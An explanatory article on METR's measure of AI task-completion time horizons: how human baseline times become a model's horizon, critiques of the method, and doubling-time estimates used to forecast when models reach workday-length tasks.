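# Extrapolating AI task-length trends to a full workday of autonomy: the assumptions and where they could fail

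## The argument from task length to a day's autonomous work

An AI model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds about half the time, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the measure in March 2025. Its researchers give a model many tasks and find out how long each one takes a skilled person. The time horizon of the best models has doubled every few months, and many people have extrapolated this trend to tasks of several hours, then to a full workday, then to a month.

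Each year the best models complete tasks that take people longer, and the length of those tasks doubles at a fairly steady rate. If models manage one-hour tasks today, three more doublings would bring them to eight hours, a full workday. A little over two doublings after that would bring them to a 40-hour week, and another two to a month. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found a doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. At that rate, models would go from one-hour to eight-hour tasks in 21 months. METR (2026) found a doubling every 89 days for models since 2024, which would shorten that to about nine months. This argument doesn't require knowing how the models work inside or which invention will improve them next.

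### What the hours count

Three of METR's test tasks illustrate the scale. In a three-second task, a person picks out the shell script (a file of commands for the computer) from four file names. In a 56-minute task, a programmer writes a Python script that converts data from one format to another, working out the conversion rules from example files. In an eight-hour task, a programmer takes a tool that simulates financial trades on past data and rewrites its slow parts for a graphics processor, aiming to make it thirty times faster without losing any function. Kwa and colleagues judge that tasks start to have value as standalone projects at around an hour.

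A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in skilled-human working time, at which its estimated success rate is 50%. The 80% horizon is the equivalent length for a success rate of 80%. A model typically fails some tasks shorter than its horizon and completes some longer ones. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, which published the first results, reported that the best models at the time completed nearly all the tasks that took people under four minutes, but fewer than one in ten of those that took more than about four hours. The 50% horizon lies between those lengths, where a curve fitted to the results crosses 50%.

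The doubling time is how long the frontier time horizon takes to double, based on model release dates. A workday here means eight hours of skilled-human working time, a work week 40 hours and a work month 167. Kwa and colleagues use 167 hours rather than all the hours in a calendar month, which would be an unfair comparison because people cannot work around the clock.

### Human working time and running time

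The hours on METR's chart are the time people took to do the tasks. The calculation does not include how long the model took, so the chart does not measure a model's endurance. People often misread the chart. Ian King, for example, writing for investors in Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, took it to show how long AI systems can stay on task before they start making mistakes, and concluded that this attention span was doubling every seven months.

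*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports a figure of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. This refers to tasks that would take a human programmer 12 hours; the model might finish one in forty minutes or in two days. Thomas Kwa, the first author of the 2025 paper, wrote in a note METR published in January 2026 that the time horizon "is not the length of time AIs can work independently"; it is the amount of serial human labour they can replace with a 50% success rate. (Serial labour is work that one person does step by step, rather than work split among a team.) He added that when models do solve a task, they are usually much faster than people.

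Claims about running time are easy to confuse with horizons because both are given in hours. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, recalls that in late 2025 Anthropic said Claude could work on its own for more than 30 hours and build a whole workplace chat application similar to Slack. METR estimated the 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from about the same time, at 4 hours 49 minutes. The two figures do not conflict, because Anthropic was describing how long an agent kept going on one project, while METR was estimating a success rate over many tasks of known human length. Running time also depends on how fast the agent works and how often it retraces its steps, so 30 hours of running could cover only an afternoon's worth of human work, and a few hours could cover a week's.

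In this argument, a workday of autonomy means that an agent completes, without human intervention, a task that would take a skilled person eight hours. Whether the agent takes twenty minutes or all night affects the cost but not the time horizon.

### Where the idea came from

The idea predates the chart. In 2020, Joseph Carlsmith and Ajeya Cotra worked on what became known as the "bio-anchors" framework in reports on how much computing power advanced AI might need. As Kwa and colleagues summarise it, the framework relates the computation used to train a model to the "effective horizon length" of the tasks it would have to master before it could transform the economy. Training on longer tasks takes more computation because each attempt takes longer.

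In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, Richard Ngo (2023) proposed using task length to define degrees of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means a system that can match people across most intellectual work. In his scheme, a "t-AGI" outperforms the majority of experts at most kinds of intellectual work when each expert has an amount of time t for the task. A one-second AGI would answer trivia questions and recognise objects, a one-hour AGI would sit exams and give legal opinions, and a one-month AGI would found a startup or write a new operating system. The definition limits only the human's time. When a commenter thought it unfair to give the AI longer than the person, Ngo replied that this was the whole point of the framework. METR's measure has the same asymmetry.

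Ngo's intuition was that task length matters so much because staying coherent over time is hard, even for people, and because the longer a language model works on something, the further it drifts from the situations in its training data. Two years later, METR's researchers similarly wrote that AI agents seemed to struggle more with stringing many actions together than with the skills needed for any single step.

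Ngo also made what may be the first extrapolation of this kind, in the comments under his own post. Someone asked how long it would be before AI could act coherently over several days. Ngo estimated six or seven years, in an answer he called haphazard, and said he could be persuaded to double or halve that estimate. He put systems at the time at about one second, took a day to be roughly 10,000 seconds, and guessed that the length would grow tenfold every year and a half. That growth rate is equivalent to doubling about every five and a half months, which falls between the two rates that METR later measured.

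Two objections in the same thread remain unresolved. One commenter expected the growth to start slowly and then speed up, because models that had mastered half-hour tasks would soon generalise to much longer ones and would also help with AI research. Another doubted that all month-long tasks belong in one category. He wrote that summarising a 10,000-page book and doing original research on a new kind of lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) each take a person a month. He thought that AI might soon manage the summary, but that language models would never manage the research. Ngo agreed that AI would not master all one-month tasks at once, but he still expected it to master them closer together than one would guess without his framework.

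In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues at METR added measurements. They assembled 170 tasks, timed skilled people on most of them, and ran 12 leading models from 2019 to 2025 on the same set. Their claim is much narrower than Ngo's. It concerns mostly software and research tasks, and a model succeeds if it reaches a fixed standard, whereas Ngo asked for systems that beat most experts at most kinds of thinking. They warn that a one-month horizon on software tasks is not the same as a one-month AGI.

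### Why forecasters took it up

Before 2025, it was hard to draw a long trend line for AI because models reached the top of each benchmark (a standard test) within a few years, and scores on one benchmark were not comparable with scores on the next. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, a 2025 essay by Steve Newman published by Second Thoughts, explains how METR solved this problem. No single test has questions easy enough for GPT-2 (OpenAI, 2019) and hard enough for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic, early 2025). But METR could time people on any task and use those times to put easy and hard tests on one scale. It placed GPT-2 at two seconds and Claude at about 50 minutes.

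The unit is also easy to grasp. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a post from early 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, calls this the most useful framework for making benchmark results intuitive. And because the trend is steep, even large measurement errors shift the forecast relatively little. METR's researchers pointed out that if every horizon on the chart were ten times too high, the arrival dates would move by only about two years, since a factor of ten is a little more than three doublings.

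Forecasters quickly adopted METR's task-length benchmark. According to Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, called it the best available benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI. Witkin himself thinks it is almost useless for that purpose. Naam, another critic, notes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that other well-known forecasts of a rapid AI takeoff often rest on the same data. A 2026 post, *METR Time Horizons*, used tenfold growth per year to derive a median forecast of three years until AGI. By April 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, Wall Street investors were studying METR's chart as closely as AI researchers were.

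Newman complained that readers had taken the paper by Kwa and colleagues as confirmation that AGI would arrive within five years, when its forecast was conditional on the results carrying over to real software work. MIT Technology Review blamed the frequent misinterpretation on the complexity of the chart's measures, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

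### The six premises

To get from METR's chart to the claim that a model can do a day's work unattended, one has to accept six things.

1. Human time tracks difficulty for AI. Tasks that take skilled people longer must also be harder for models, at least on average. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, spells out the form this takes in METR's method: difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time, so each doubling of the time adds the same amount of difficulty.

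2. The tasks represent the work of interest. METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and in the 2025 suite a program scored every one of them. Anyone who draws conclusions about an engineer's ordinary day, or an accountant's, takes it that performance on those tasks carries over.

3. The chosen success rate is informative. The headline figure is the length at which a model succeeds half the time, and few employers would accept that from a colleague. Success at one half has to tell us something about how the model does at the rate that the work in question requires.

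4. The measure holds on very long tasks. To place a model at a day or a week, METR needs tasks of that length that the model sometimes fails, along with trustworthy human times for them. Its first suite had 14 tasks of eight hours or more, and the suite of January 2026 had 31.

5. Growth continues. The doubling is a pattern in past data, and something produced it, whether more computing power, better training methods or both. To extend the line is to suppose that these causes will persist, or that others will take over at about the same pace.

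6. Success on separate tasks amounts to a day's autonomy. In METR's tests each task comes with its own instructions and ends with a score, while in workplaces, as Lee observes, tasks connect to one another, involve other people, and have goals that shift along the way. The last step of the argument treats a model that can do an eight-hour task of the first kind as able to do a day of the second.

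These premises can fail separately, with different consequences. If growth slows, a full workday of autonomy arrives later, but the rest of the argument stands. If human time is a poor guide to difficulty, or if the longest tasks give misleading results, the time horizon itself is wrong. Even if the time horizon is accurate and the doubling perfectly regular, a model with an eight-hour horizon might be unable to do anyone's job for a day, because the test tasks were unlike the job or because succeeding half the time is not reliable enough. That last possibility has become more pressing since early 2026, when METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 passed eight hours, although Lee points out that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours.

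## How human working time becomes a model's time horizon

The arithmetic for converting people's working times into a model's time horizon is simple, and most of the argument about the result is over the human times used.

### Tasks and timed people

Kwa and colleagues drew their 170 tasks from three sets. HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplied 97, which take people between one minute and 30 hours. Seven came from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems that people work on for eight hours each. In one, the person gets a language model whose internal table of words has been scrambled and has to restore as much of its performance as possible. The remaining 66 are single steps that take between one and 30 seconds. METR wrote these for the study because GPT-3 failed every longer task, and without them the chart could not have covered the years before 2023.

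Each task then needs a human completion time. METR used more than 800 timed human attempts, called baselines, totaling 2,529 hours. For the longer tasks, it hired contractors from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity who averaged about five years' experience. They worked in the same computer environment as the AI agents, and METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating. They earned bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than other people on the same task. METR's own staff did the one-step tasks in a special web app, because the normal setup adds seconds or even tens of seconds to each attempt, which is longer than some of those tasks take.

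METR calculates a task's length as the geometric mean of the times people took in successful attempts. If three people finish a task in one, two and four hours, METR would rate it at two hours, which is the cube root of the three times multiplied together. The ordinary average would be two hours and 20 minutes. The geometric mean gives a single slow person less weight, which suits working times because some people take several times as long as the rest. Kwa estimates in a January note on the method's limits (METR, 2026) that ordinary averages would make the times about 25 per cent longer.

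METR had no successful baseline for 21 HCAST tasks, so its researchers estimated the lengths of those tasks from similar tasks and from trial runs done under looser conditions. In the larger suite of January 2026, TH1.1, 29 per cent of the tasks have estimated rather than measured times.

Many people failed the longer tasks. On HCAST and RE-Bench, 286 of 558 human baseline attempts succeeded. METR excludes the failed attempts when it estimates how long a task takes, because many people failed for reasons that don't apply to a model. They lacked expertise for that particular task, got bored, or gave up early to move on to a task where they expected to earn more. But when someone gives up after six hours, their attempt still shows that the task can take more than six hours. Excluding such attempts makes the estimated task lengths too short, especially for the longest tasks, where people often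 succeeded less than half the time. This in turn makes the models' time horizons too low.

Kwa and colleagues also calculated a time horizon for the baseliners, treating them as if they were a model, and got about an hour and a half. They consider this figure artificially low because they had paid these people for up to eight hours per task, and they blame the incentive to give up. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* takes the human failures more seriously, arguing that models should be compared with these imperfect human success rates rather than with a 50% target for tasks of every length. The result then depends heavily on how well the baseliners performed. According to a comment on *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a post about this method, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 would be only 35.9 minutes if well-motivated people did about twice as well on METR's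 longest tasks as its baseliners did.

### From test runs to a curve

METR ran each model about eight times on each task. The model worked as an agent through a scaffold, a program that passes its commands to a computer and returns the output, until it submitted an answer or used up its allowance. Some tasks give partial scores, which METR converts to pass or fail. On HCAST, the pass mark is the target score the baseliners also had to reach. On RE-Bench, people had a fixed eight hours to score as high as possible, and the pass mark is the average score of those who worked for seven to nine hours. These people could use AI tools, which may have set the mark too high.

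For each model, METR then fits a logistic curve:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the probability that the model completes a task, and t is the task's human time. The fit estimates h, the model's 50% horizon, and β (beta), the steepness of its curve. The function σ (sigma) turns any number into a probability using σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which is close to 0 when x is large and negative, exactly one half when x is 0, and close to 1 when x is large and positive. When a task's human time equals h, the two logarithms cancel and the predicted success rate is one half. The rate is higher for shorter tasks. With a larger β, success drops more sharply around h instead of declining gradually over a wide range of lengths.

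Suppose, to take an invented example, that a model attempts four tasks eight times each:

| Human time | Successes in eight runs | Observed rate | Rate on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 7 | 88% | 88% |
| 1 hour | 6 | 75% | 73% |
| 4 hours | 2 | 25% | 27% |
| 8 hours | 1 | 13% | 12% |

The values that make these results most probable are h = 2 hours and β = 1.46, using natural logarithms. This model therefore has a 50% horizon of two hours, although none of the four tasks takes two hours. For the one-hour task, log 2 − log 1 is 0.69. Multiplying by 1.46 gives 1.01, and σ(1.01) is 0.73. The same curve gives a horizon at any other success rate. METR (2026) gives the formula in a note on its modelling assumptions, and also reports there that until March 2026 its code mistakenly added a penalty term to the fit, so the fitted values were not the ones that made the results most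 probable.

Tasks come in families, such as crossword puzzles of different sizes, and a model that can do one task in a family can often do the others. METR therefore gives each task in a family of n tasks a weight of 1/√n. To estimate the uncertainty, it repeatedly samples families, tasks and runs at random, with replacement, and refits the curve each time. For Claude Opus 4.5, whose horizon METR estimated at 4 hours 49 minutes, the 95% interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

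If people had taken twice as long over every task, every horizon would double and the slope of the trend would stay the same. Many of the disputes below are about whether an error in the human times is the same proportion for every task or a larger proportion for longer tasks.

### Does longer mean harder for a model?

The formula does not guarantee that human working time predicts how often models succeed at a task. Kwa and colleagues tested whether it does by averaging all models' success rates on each task and comparing the averages with the logarithm of human time. The R² was about 0.83, so human time accounts for roughly four-fifths of the variation in average success between tasks.

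That is a strong correlation, but the wide range of task lengths makes it easier to achieve. A 30-hour task is about 100,000 times as long as a one-second task, and almost any measure of size would separate the two. The first version of GPT-4 passed 98 per cent of the one-step tasks and 23 per cent of the HCAST tasks, so a good part of the correlation comes from the difference between the two sets. Length also doesn't capture everything that makes a task hard for models. After subtracting the success rate that each task's length predicts, Kwa and colleagues still found a correlation of 0.38 between models, which tended to do unexpectedly well or badly on the same tasks.

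In one small experiment in the paper, changes that made a task slower for people made it easier for a model. In the original task, a person or model searches a collection of documents for a fact in "the AR report". METR made a messier version with meaningless file and folder names and a prompt that no longer mentioned the report. People now needed 53 minutes instead of 24, which more than doubled the task's length by METR's rating, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 rose from 34 to 50 per cent. In the original version, o1 often searched for the words "AR report", found nothing because the document had a slightly different name, and guessed. Without that clue, it searched more widely.

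The relationship is also weaker for some other kinds of work. METR found only a low correlation between human time and success on video-understanding tasks. Kwa writes in his note for METR that OpenAI saw no correlation between models' success on freelance programming jobs and the jobs' prices, which ought to be a decent proxy for engineers' hours. He says he still doesn't know why.

### A workday of whose work?

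METR's baseliners are skilled, but they come to each task as outsiders. This matters little for most HCAST tasks, which METR designed to need little background knowledge, but real work in a company usually needs a lot of it. To see how much difference this makes, Kwa and colleagues took five real issues (requests to fix or improve something) from one of METR's own code repositories and split one that contained two separate jobs. The repository's maintainers, who know the code well, had resolved the issues as part of their normal work. METR then timed outside contractors on several of the issues and had three models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, attempt them all. Maintainers graded the results as they would a colleague's pull request (a proposed change to shared code).

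METR has times from both groups for four of the jobs:

| Job | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue 1 | 5 min | 81 min | 16 | 76 min |
| Issue 8 | 20 min | 113 min | 5.5 | 93 min |
| Issue 9, second part | 5 min | 69 min | 14 | 64 min |
| Issue 11 | 5 min | 93 min | 18.6 | 88 min |

The contractors took about 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers, and on Issue 8 the contractor's solution still needed changes before the maintainers could accept it. The models performed roughly as well as the contractors' times predicted and worse than the maintainers' times predicted. Issue 11, for example, asked for simple comments in ten files. A maintainer did it in under five minutes, so it should have been easy for o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes. The models failed in all of about 30 runs. Those failures are much less surprising given the contractor's time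 of 93 minutes. But the match is loose. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a horizon of 29 minutes and still solved the second part of Issue 9, which took a contractor 69 minutes, in all five attempts.

An eight-hour horizon should therefore be read as eight hours of work for a capable newcomer. The equivalent time for an insider depends on how one interprets four pairs of numbers. If their ratios hold for tasks of any length, a newcomer's workday corresponds to between 27 minutes and an hour and 36 minutes of a maintainer's time. A model with an eight-hour horizon would then be able to replace about an hour of an experienced employee's day.

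The last column of the table shows that contractors took 64 to 93 minutes longer than maintainers, whether the maintainer took five minutes or 20. This suggests a milder reading, in which the contractors may have spent about an hour learning how the code and its tools worked, then worked at a fairly normal speed. METR noticed that contractors were often unfamiliar with the tools this repository uses. If the extra time is the same for longer tasks, a task that takes a newcomer eight hours would still take a maintainer six and a half to seven.

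In METR's check of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark made from real issues in open-source projects, estimated and actual times differed greatly for short issues but hardly at all for long ones, which fits the milder reading. The benchmark's annotators had estimated how long each issue would take an engineer with a few hours' experience of the code. METR's baseliners took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes on four issues estimated at under 15 minutes, and between two and three hours on two issues estimated at one to four hours.

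These findings rest on ten tasks, none of which took close to a full day in METR's timings, either for a maintainer or for the engineer an annotator imagined doing the work. Long projects can also depend on knowledge that takes much longer than an hour to pick up. Kwa and colleagues note that junior software engineers often need weeks before they contribute anything of value. For work of that kind, the gap between newcomer and insider could stay wide at eight hours or more. Unlike the contractors, the models knew the tools well but struggled with the wider context of the codebase, so the time a newcomer needs to learn the tools may be a poor guide to what makes the work hard for a model.

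### Equal multiples of time, unequal steps in difficulty

In October 2026, Fithian and his co-author Drew Nguyen, statisticians at UC Berkeley, used METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 models to test whether each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. They replaced the straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of time with a curve fitted to the data, which could bend but never slope downwards. In the fuller of their two versions, each task also has its own difficulty, inferred largely from the models' successes and failures, so human time predicts difficulty only on average. The approach comes from item response theory, a set of methods from educational testing for estimating the ability of pupils and the difficulty of questions together.

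The fitted curve rises fairly steadily except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat, so a task that takes a person 25 minutes is hardly more difficult for a model than one that takes 3 minutes. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

Nguyen and Fithian checked whether the bend was just fitting noise by repeatedly holding back about a fifth of the task families and predicting the models' results on them. Both of their versions beat the straight line on all 12 scores they computed. Much of the improvement came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 period. For most individual models the advantage is too small to distinguish from chance, so the evidence comes from the pooled results.

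METR's recordings of people doing the tasks point to a possible cause of the flat stretch. Kwa and colleagues watched 50 of these baselines and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three-quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Differences in length between such tasks may partly reflect the length of the instructions, which has little to do with how hard the work is for a model.

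The bend barely affects the straight line on METR's chart if the line is read as a record of growing ability. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. When they plot each model's ability score instead of its horizon, on a suitable scale, the points almost coincide with METR's (R² = 0.996). METR's simpler fit gives nearly the same picture of ability because the flat stretch is short and a model's score depends on its results across the whole suite.

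The line is less trustworthy as a measure of hours. If ability grew at a constant pace, models' time horizons would rise quickly from 2 to 30 minutes, and progress would then appear to slow even though its pace had not changed. With the bent curve, some models from that period have time horizons outside METR's original 95% intervals.

METR's estimates of around eight hours for the strongest models don't depend much on this dispute, because the straight and bent curves nearly coincide there, but extrapolations beyond eight hours do. They assume that difficulty will keep rising with the logarithm of time, as it has on tasks of up to about a day, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in advance why it must. If difficulty flattened again above eight hours, models could move from day-long to week-long tasks with little improvement. If it rose steeply instead, they would stay near a day for much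 longer, even with ability growing exactly as before.

The reanalysis also shows how much tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. In 83 per cent of cases, a model either succeeded in every run of a task or failed in every run. If METR's curve gave the right probability for each task and the runs were independent, this would happen in about 60 per cent of cases. At lengths near its horizon, a model therefore usually completes some tasks every time and fails others every time, so real results are less smooth than the invented example above. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) makes the related criticism that METR does not model this variation, so its horizons describe a task of typical difficulty for its length.

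### Objections to hours as a scale

Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis argue in *The latest AI scaling graph*, a 2025 post, that the vertical axis of METR's chart is arbitrary, though Marcus praises the quality of METR's tasks. The time a person needs to count the words in a passage depends almost entirely on the passage's length, and the time needed to answer a question depends on the question, the reader's knowledge and the tools at hand. GPT-4 has a horizon of four minutes on METR's tasks, but they suspect that one could choose reasonable sets of word-counting and question-answering tasks that would put its horizon at 30 seconds or at 20 minutes. They also give the example of songwriting, since Bob Dylan wrote some songs in an afternoon, while Leonard Cohen worked on "Hallelujah" on and off for half a decade.

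Critics are right that a horizon has no meaning apart from a set of tasks. Kwa and colleagues themselves describe the measure as relative to a domain, a selection of tasks, and the skill and knowledge of the people timed. The objection is weaker against comparisons between models, because they all face the same tasks. A suite that suits AI raises every model's horizon, which is why Kwa and colleagues trust the slope of the trend more than the horizon of any single model.

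This defence works only if the mix of tasks stays the same. METR acknowledges that the tasks it added to its suite in January 2026 probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and so they produced a slightly different trend. If the mix varies with task length, so that long tasks suit AI better or worse than short ones, the slope of the trend will be wrong.

Adam Scholl (2025), in *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, doubts that time can measure difficulty. Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory, and Roald Amundsen took about three to sail through the Northwest Passage, but it makes little sense to call the voyage three-fifths as hard. A task can be hard because it demands physical effort, computation, persuasion or scientific insight, and Scholl is sceptical that hours are a common unit for all of these. He also does not see how a longer "time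 horizon" would explain what was unusual about Isaac Newton.

METR's best answer is that it tried to leave out one of these kinds of difficulty, the need for expertise. In *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Daniel Filan put a similar worry to Rein, a co-author of the 2025 paper. A simple differential equation may take people who can solve it no longer than multiplying 67 by 34 by hand takes people who can do that, yet the equation seems harder. Rein replied that the usual benchmarks already measure difficulty by how few people can do a task, and that models do very well on those, even solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems, but struggle with errands slightly harder than booking a flight. He and his colleagues wanted to exclude expertise and measure something closer to the number of actions a task requires, though he said that idea was hard to define.

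This gives Scholl part of what he asks for. If length stands for the number of sensible steps in a row, a workday horizon covers work that a competent person can finish in a day. It provides no evidence about problems that very few people could solve in any amount of time, such as developing information theory. METR's suite doesn't cleanly separate the number of steps a task takes from the expertise it requires. Rein told Filan that one of the suite's long tasks, breaking a modified version of an old cryptographic algorithm, depends more on expertise than on a long series of actions.

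Some commenters under Scholl's post defended the trend as an empirical regularity that doesn't need a theory of difficulty. Scholl accepts that strange proxies sometimes predict well but thinks the case for this one is weak. Another commenter suggested rating tasks and models like chess players instead of using human time, with a task "winning" whenever a model fails it. Nguyen and Fithian's ability scores are similar to that proposal, and they line up almost perfectly with METR's horizons. This is good evidence that human time ranks the models sensibly on METR's tasks, but it doesn't extend to inventions and discoveries, which the suite does not contain.

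For the sake of argument, Witkin accepts the idea of timing people, but he attacks the way METR did it. METR recruited the 140 people behind the HCAST data mainly through its employees' professional networks. Their 286 successful baselines cover 97 tasks, or about three per task, and Witkin argues that nobody can generalise from three acquaintances to software engineers at large. He also objects that because METR paid people $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses, they earned more by working slowly.

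Rein told Filan that METR wanted people with reasonable expertise in each task, since they would do such work in practice, rather than an average for all engineers. That answers the complaint about generalising but not the one about numbers, since three people give only a very rough estimate of how long a task takes. Kwa and colleagues tested how much this matters by multiplying every task's length by a random factor drawn from the actual spread of baseline times. The forecast barely moved, because errors on individual tasks largely cancel out. They also tried using only the fastest baseline for each task, and then only the slowest, and report that their results largely held.

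Hourly pay probably lengthened the measured task times less than it might seem. A contractor who worked slowly on one task earned nothing extra, since he could have spent that time on the next task at the same rate, and he lowered his chance of the bonus for being fastest. Kwa and colleagues worried about the opposite problem, that their payments encouraged people to guess quickly or give up. If hourly pay did slow everyone down by a similar proportion, all horizons would be too high by that proportion and the doubling time would not change.

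An error that grows with task length would be more serious. Kwa argues in his note for METR that even this would have little effect on the long-run doubling time, because the task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000, or about 13 doublings. If the longest tasks took half as long as METR estimates, only one of those doublings would disappear. The same error matters more over a shorter period. Kwa credits his colleague Tom Cunningham with pointing out that most of the longer tasks have no baselines, so if METR's estimates for them are consistently too high or too low, it could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

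## The trend line and the dates it gave for a workday

On METR's chart, each model is a point placed at the date its developer first announced it. Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line through the frontier models' points, using the logarithm of the horizon:

log₂ h = a + b·d

Here h is the 50% horizon and d is the release date, counted in days. The fit estimates a, the height of the line, and b, its slope. When h doubles, log₂ h rises by one, so b is the number of doublings per day and 1/b is the doubling time. The 2025 estimate of the doubling time was 207 days, with a 95% interval from 166 to 240. At that rate, horizons grow about 3.4-fold in a year.

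Two of the points give a rough check on the doubling time. GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds in early 2019, and OpenAI's o3 had one of 110 minutes in April 2025. That is a 3,300-fold increase, or 11.7 doublings in 74 months, an average of one every 193 days. The line through all the models gives a longer doubling time, 207 days, because o3 lies well above it. Kwa and colleagues calculated that a gap this large would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.006) and wrote that progress in 2024 and early 2025 might be faster than the long-run trend.

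A straight line on a logarithmic scale means that horizons grow by a constant factor per year. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where METR posts new results, explains that METR chose this shape because it fits models released between early 2019 and March 2025 much better than linear growth, which adds the same number of minutes each year, or hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity at a finite date. METR also rejects a logistic curve, which rises and then levels off, because it had seen no sign of slowing, and without one, tiny differences in the data lead to very different estimates of where the curve will flatten.

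### Why METR trusts the slope more than the points

The individual horizon estimates are quite uncertain. In January 2026, METR estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at 60 minutes, with an interval from 32 to 106 minutes. But much of this error is common across models. If the task suite is easy, for example, every model's horizon is longer but the doubling time is unchanged. Kwa and colleagues therefore trust the slope of the trend more than the individual estimates.

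A shared error moves the date at which the line crosses eight hours, even if the slope is right. If every horizon is twice as long as it should be, the true crossing comes one doubling time later, which is 207 days on the long-run trend. When growth is faster, the doubling time is shorter, so the same error moves the date less.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a LessWrong post, tested the slope by redoing METR's calculation. METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known, even when it comes from a few people or from an estimate. The reanalysis carried the uncertainty in these times through to the results, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. The horizons were much less stable. A systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction,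 and accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47 per cent.

ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, they would have finished those tasks faster than the baseliners who did the easier ones would have, so METR would have rated the hard tasks too short. This would lower the measured horizons of the best models more than those of older models, and true growth would be faster than the chart shows.

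Changing the tasks can also alter the slope of the trend line. When METR moved from the TH1 task suite to TH1.1 in January 2026, it kept 155 of the original 170 tasks, added 73 and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55 and 11 per cent, so the old suite was not simply too easy or too hard for every model. The revision increased the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 from about 54 times that of the first GPT-4 to 91 times.

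As a result, the doubling time for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The new value is still inside the old interval of 129 to 211 days. But METR points out that this interval describes the results possible with an entirely new set of tasks, and the two suites overlap substantially. A shift from near the middle of the interval almost to its lower end is quite large for a partial change of tasks. The slope is more reliable than the individual points, but it still depends on which tasks METR includes.

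### Doubling times for different periods

METR's January table gives doubling times for three periods on both suites, with intervals for some of them:

| Models released | TH1 (170 tasks) | TH1.1 (228 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 197 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

These fits cover models up to late 2025. METR did not rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on the new tasks, so the 197-day figure combines their old horizons with new ones for later models.

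The estimated doubling time depends more on the starting year than on the task suite. On the old tasks, starting in 2024 instead of 2019 cuts the doubling time from 196 days to 109, and switching to the new tasks then cuts it to 89. The estimate that starts in 2019 is very slow to reflect a change of pace, because the early models are so far in time from the recent ones that they largely determine the slope. It was 207 days in the 2025 paper and had fallen only to 196 after most of another year of new models.

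The 89-day figure, by contrast, rests on a handful of models, and METR gives no interval for it. People also tend to start a new trend line where the points seem to turn upwards, which makes a speed-up look bigger than it is. However, Kwa and colleagues had already found evidence of a speed-up, with a doubling time of 143 days for models released in 2024 and about 70 days when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified.

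The researchers were cautious about the 70-day doubling time because that benchmark's annotators may have underestimated how long the easier issues take. That would make the measured horizon too short for a weak model that can solve only those issues, but not for stronger models, so growth between them would look too fast.

Two estimates from autumn 2026 use newer models. One is in *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026), a paper on whether companies will use coding agents to build software they now buy. The paper fits a trend to METR's TH1.1 horizons for frontier models from 2023 to April 2026, leaving out models with horizons above 16 hours, as METR does. The fitted horizon doubles every 129 days (interval 102 to 154), close to METR's 131.

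METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reported a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, from METR's evaluations of public models. METR's new task suite, TH2, dates from the same month.

These differences compound, so that in one year horizons grow 3.4-fold if they double every 207 days, sevenfold if they double every 131, tenfold at 110 and 17-fold at 89.

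### When models reached eight hours

Claude 3.7 Sonnet is a convenient starting point for estimating when AI models will reach a full-workday horizon. Anthropic released it on 24 February 2025, a few weeks before METR published the trend, and its horizon on TH1.1 is 60 minutes, three doublings short of eight hours.

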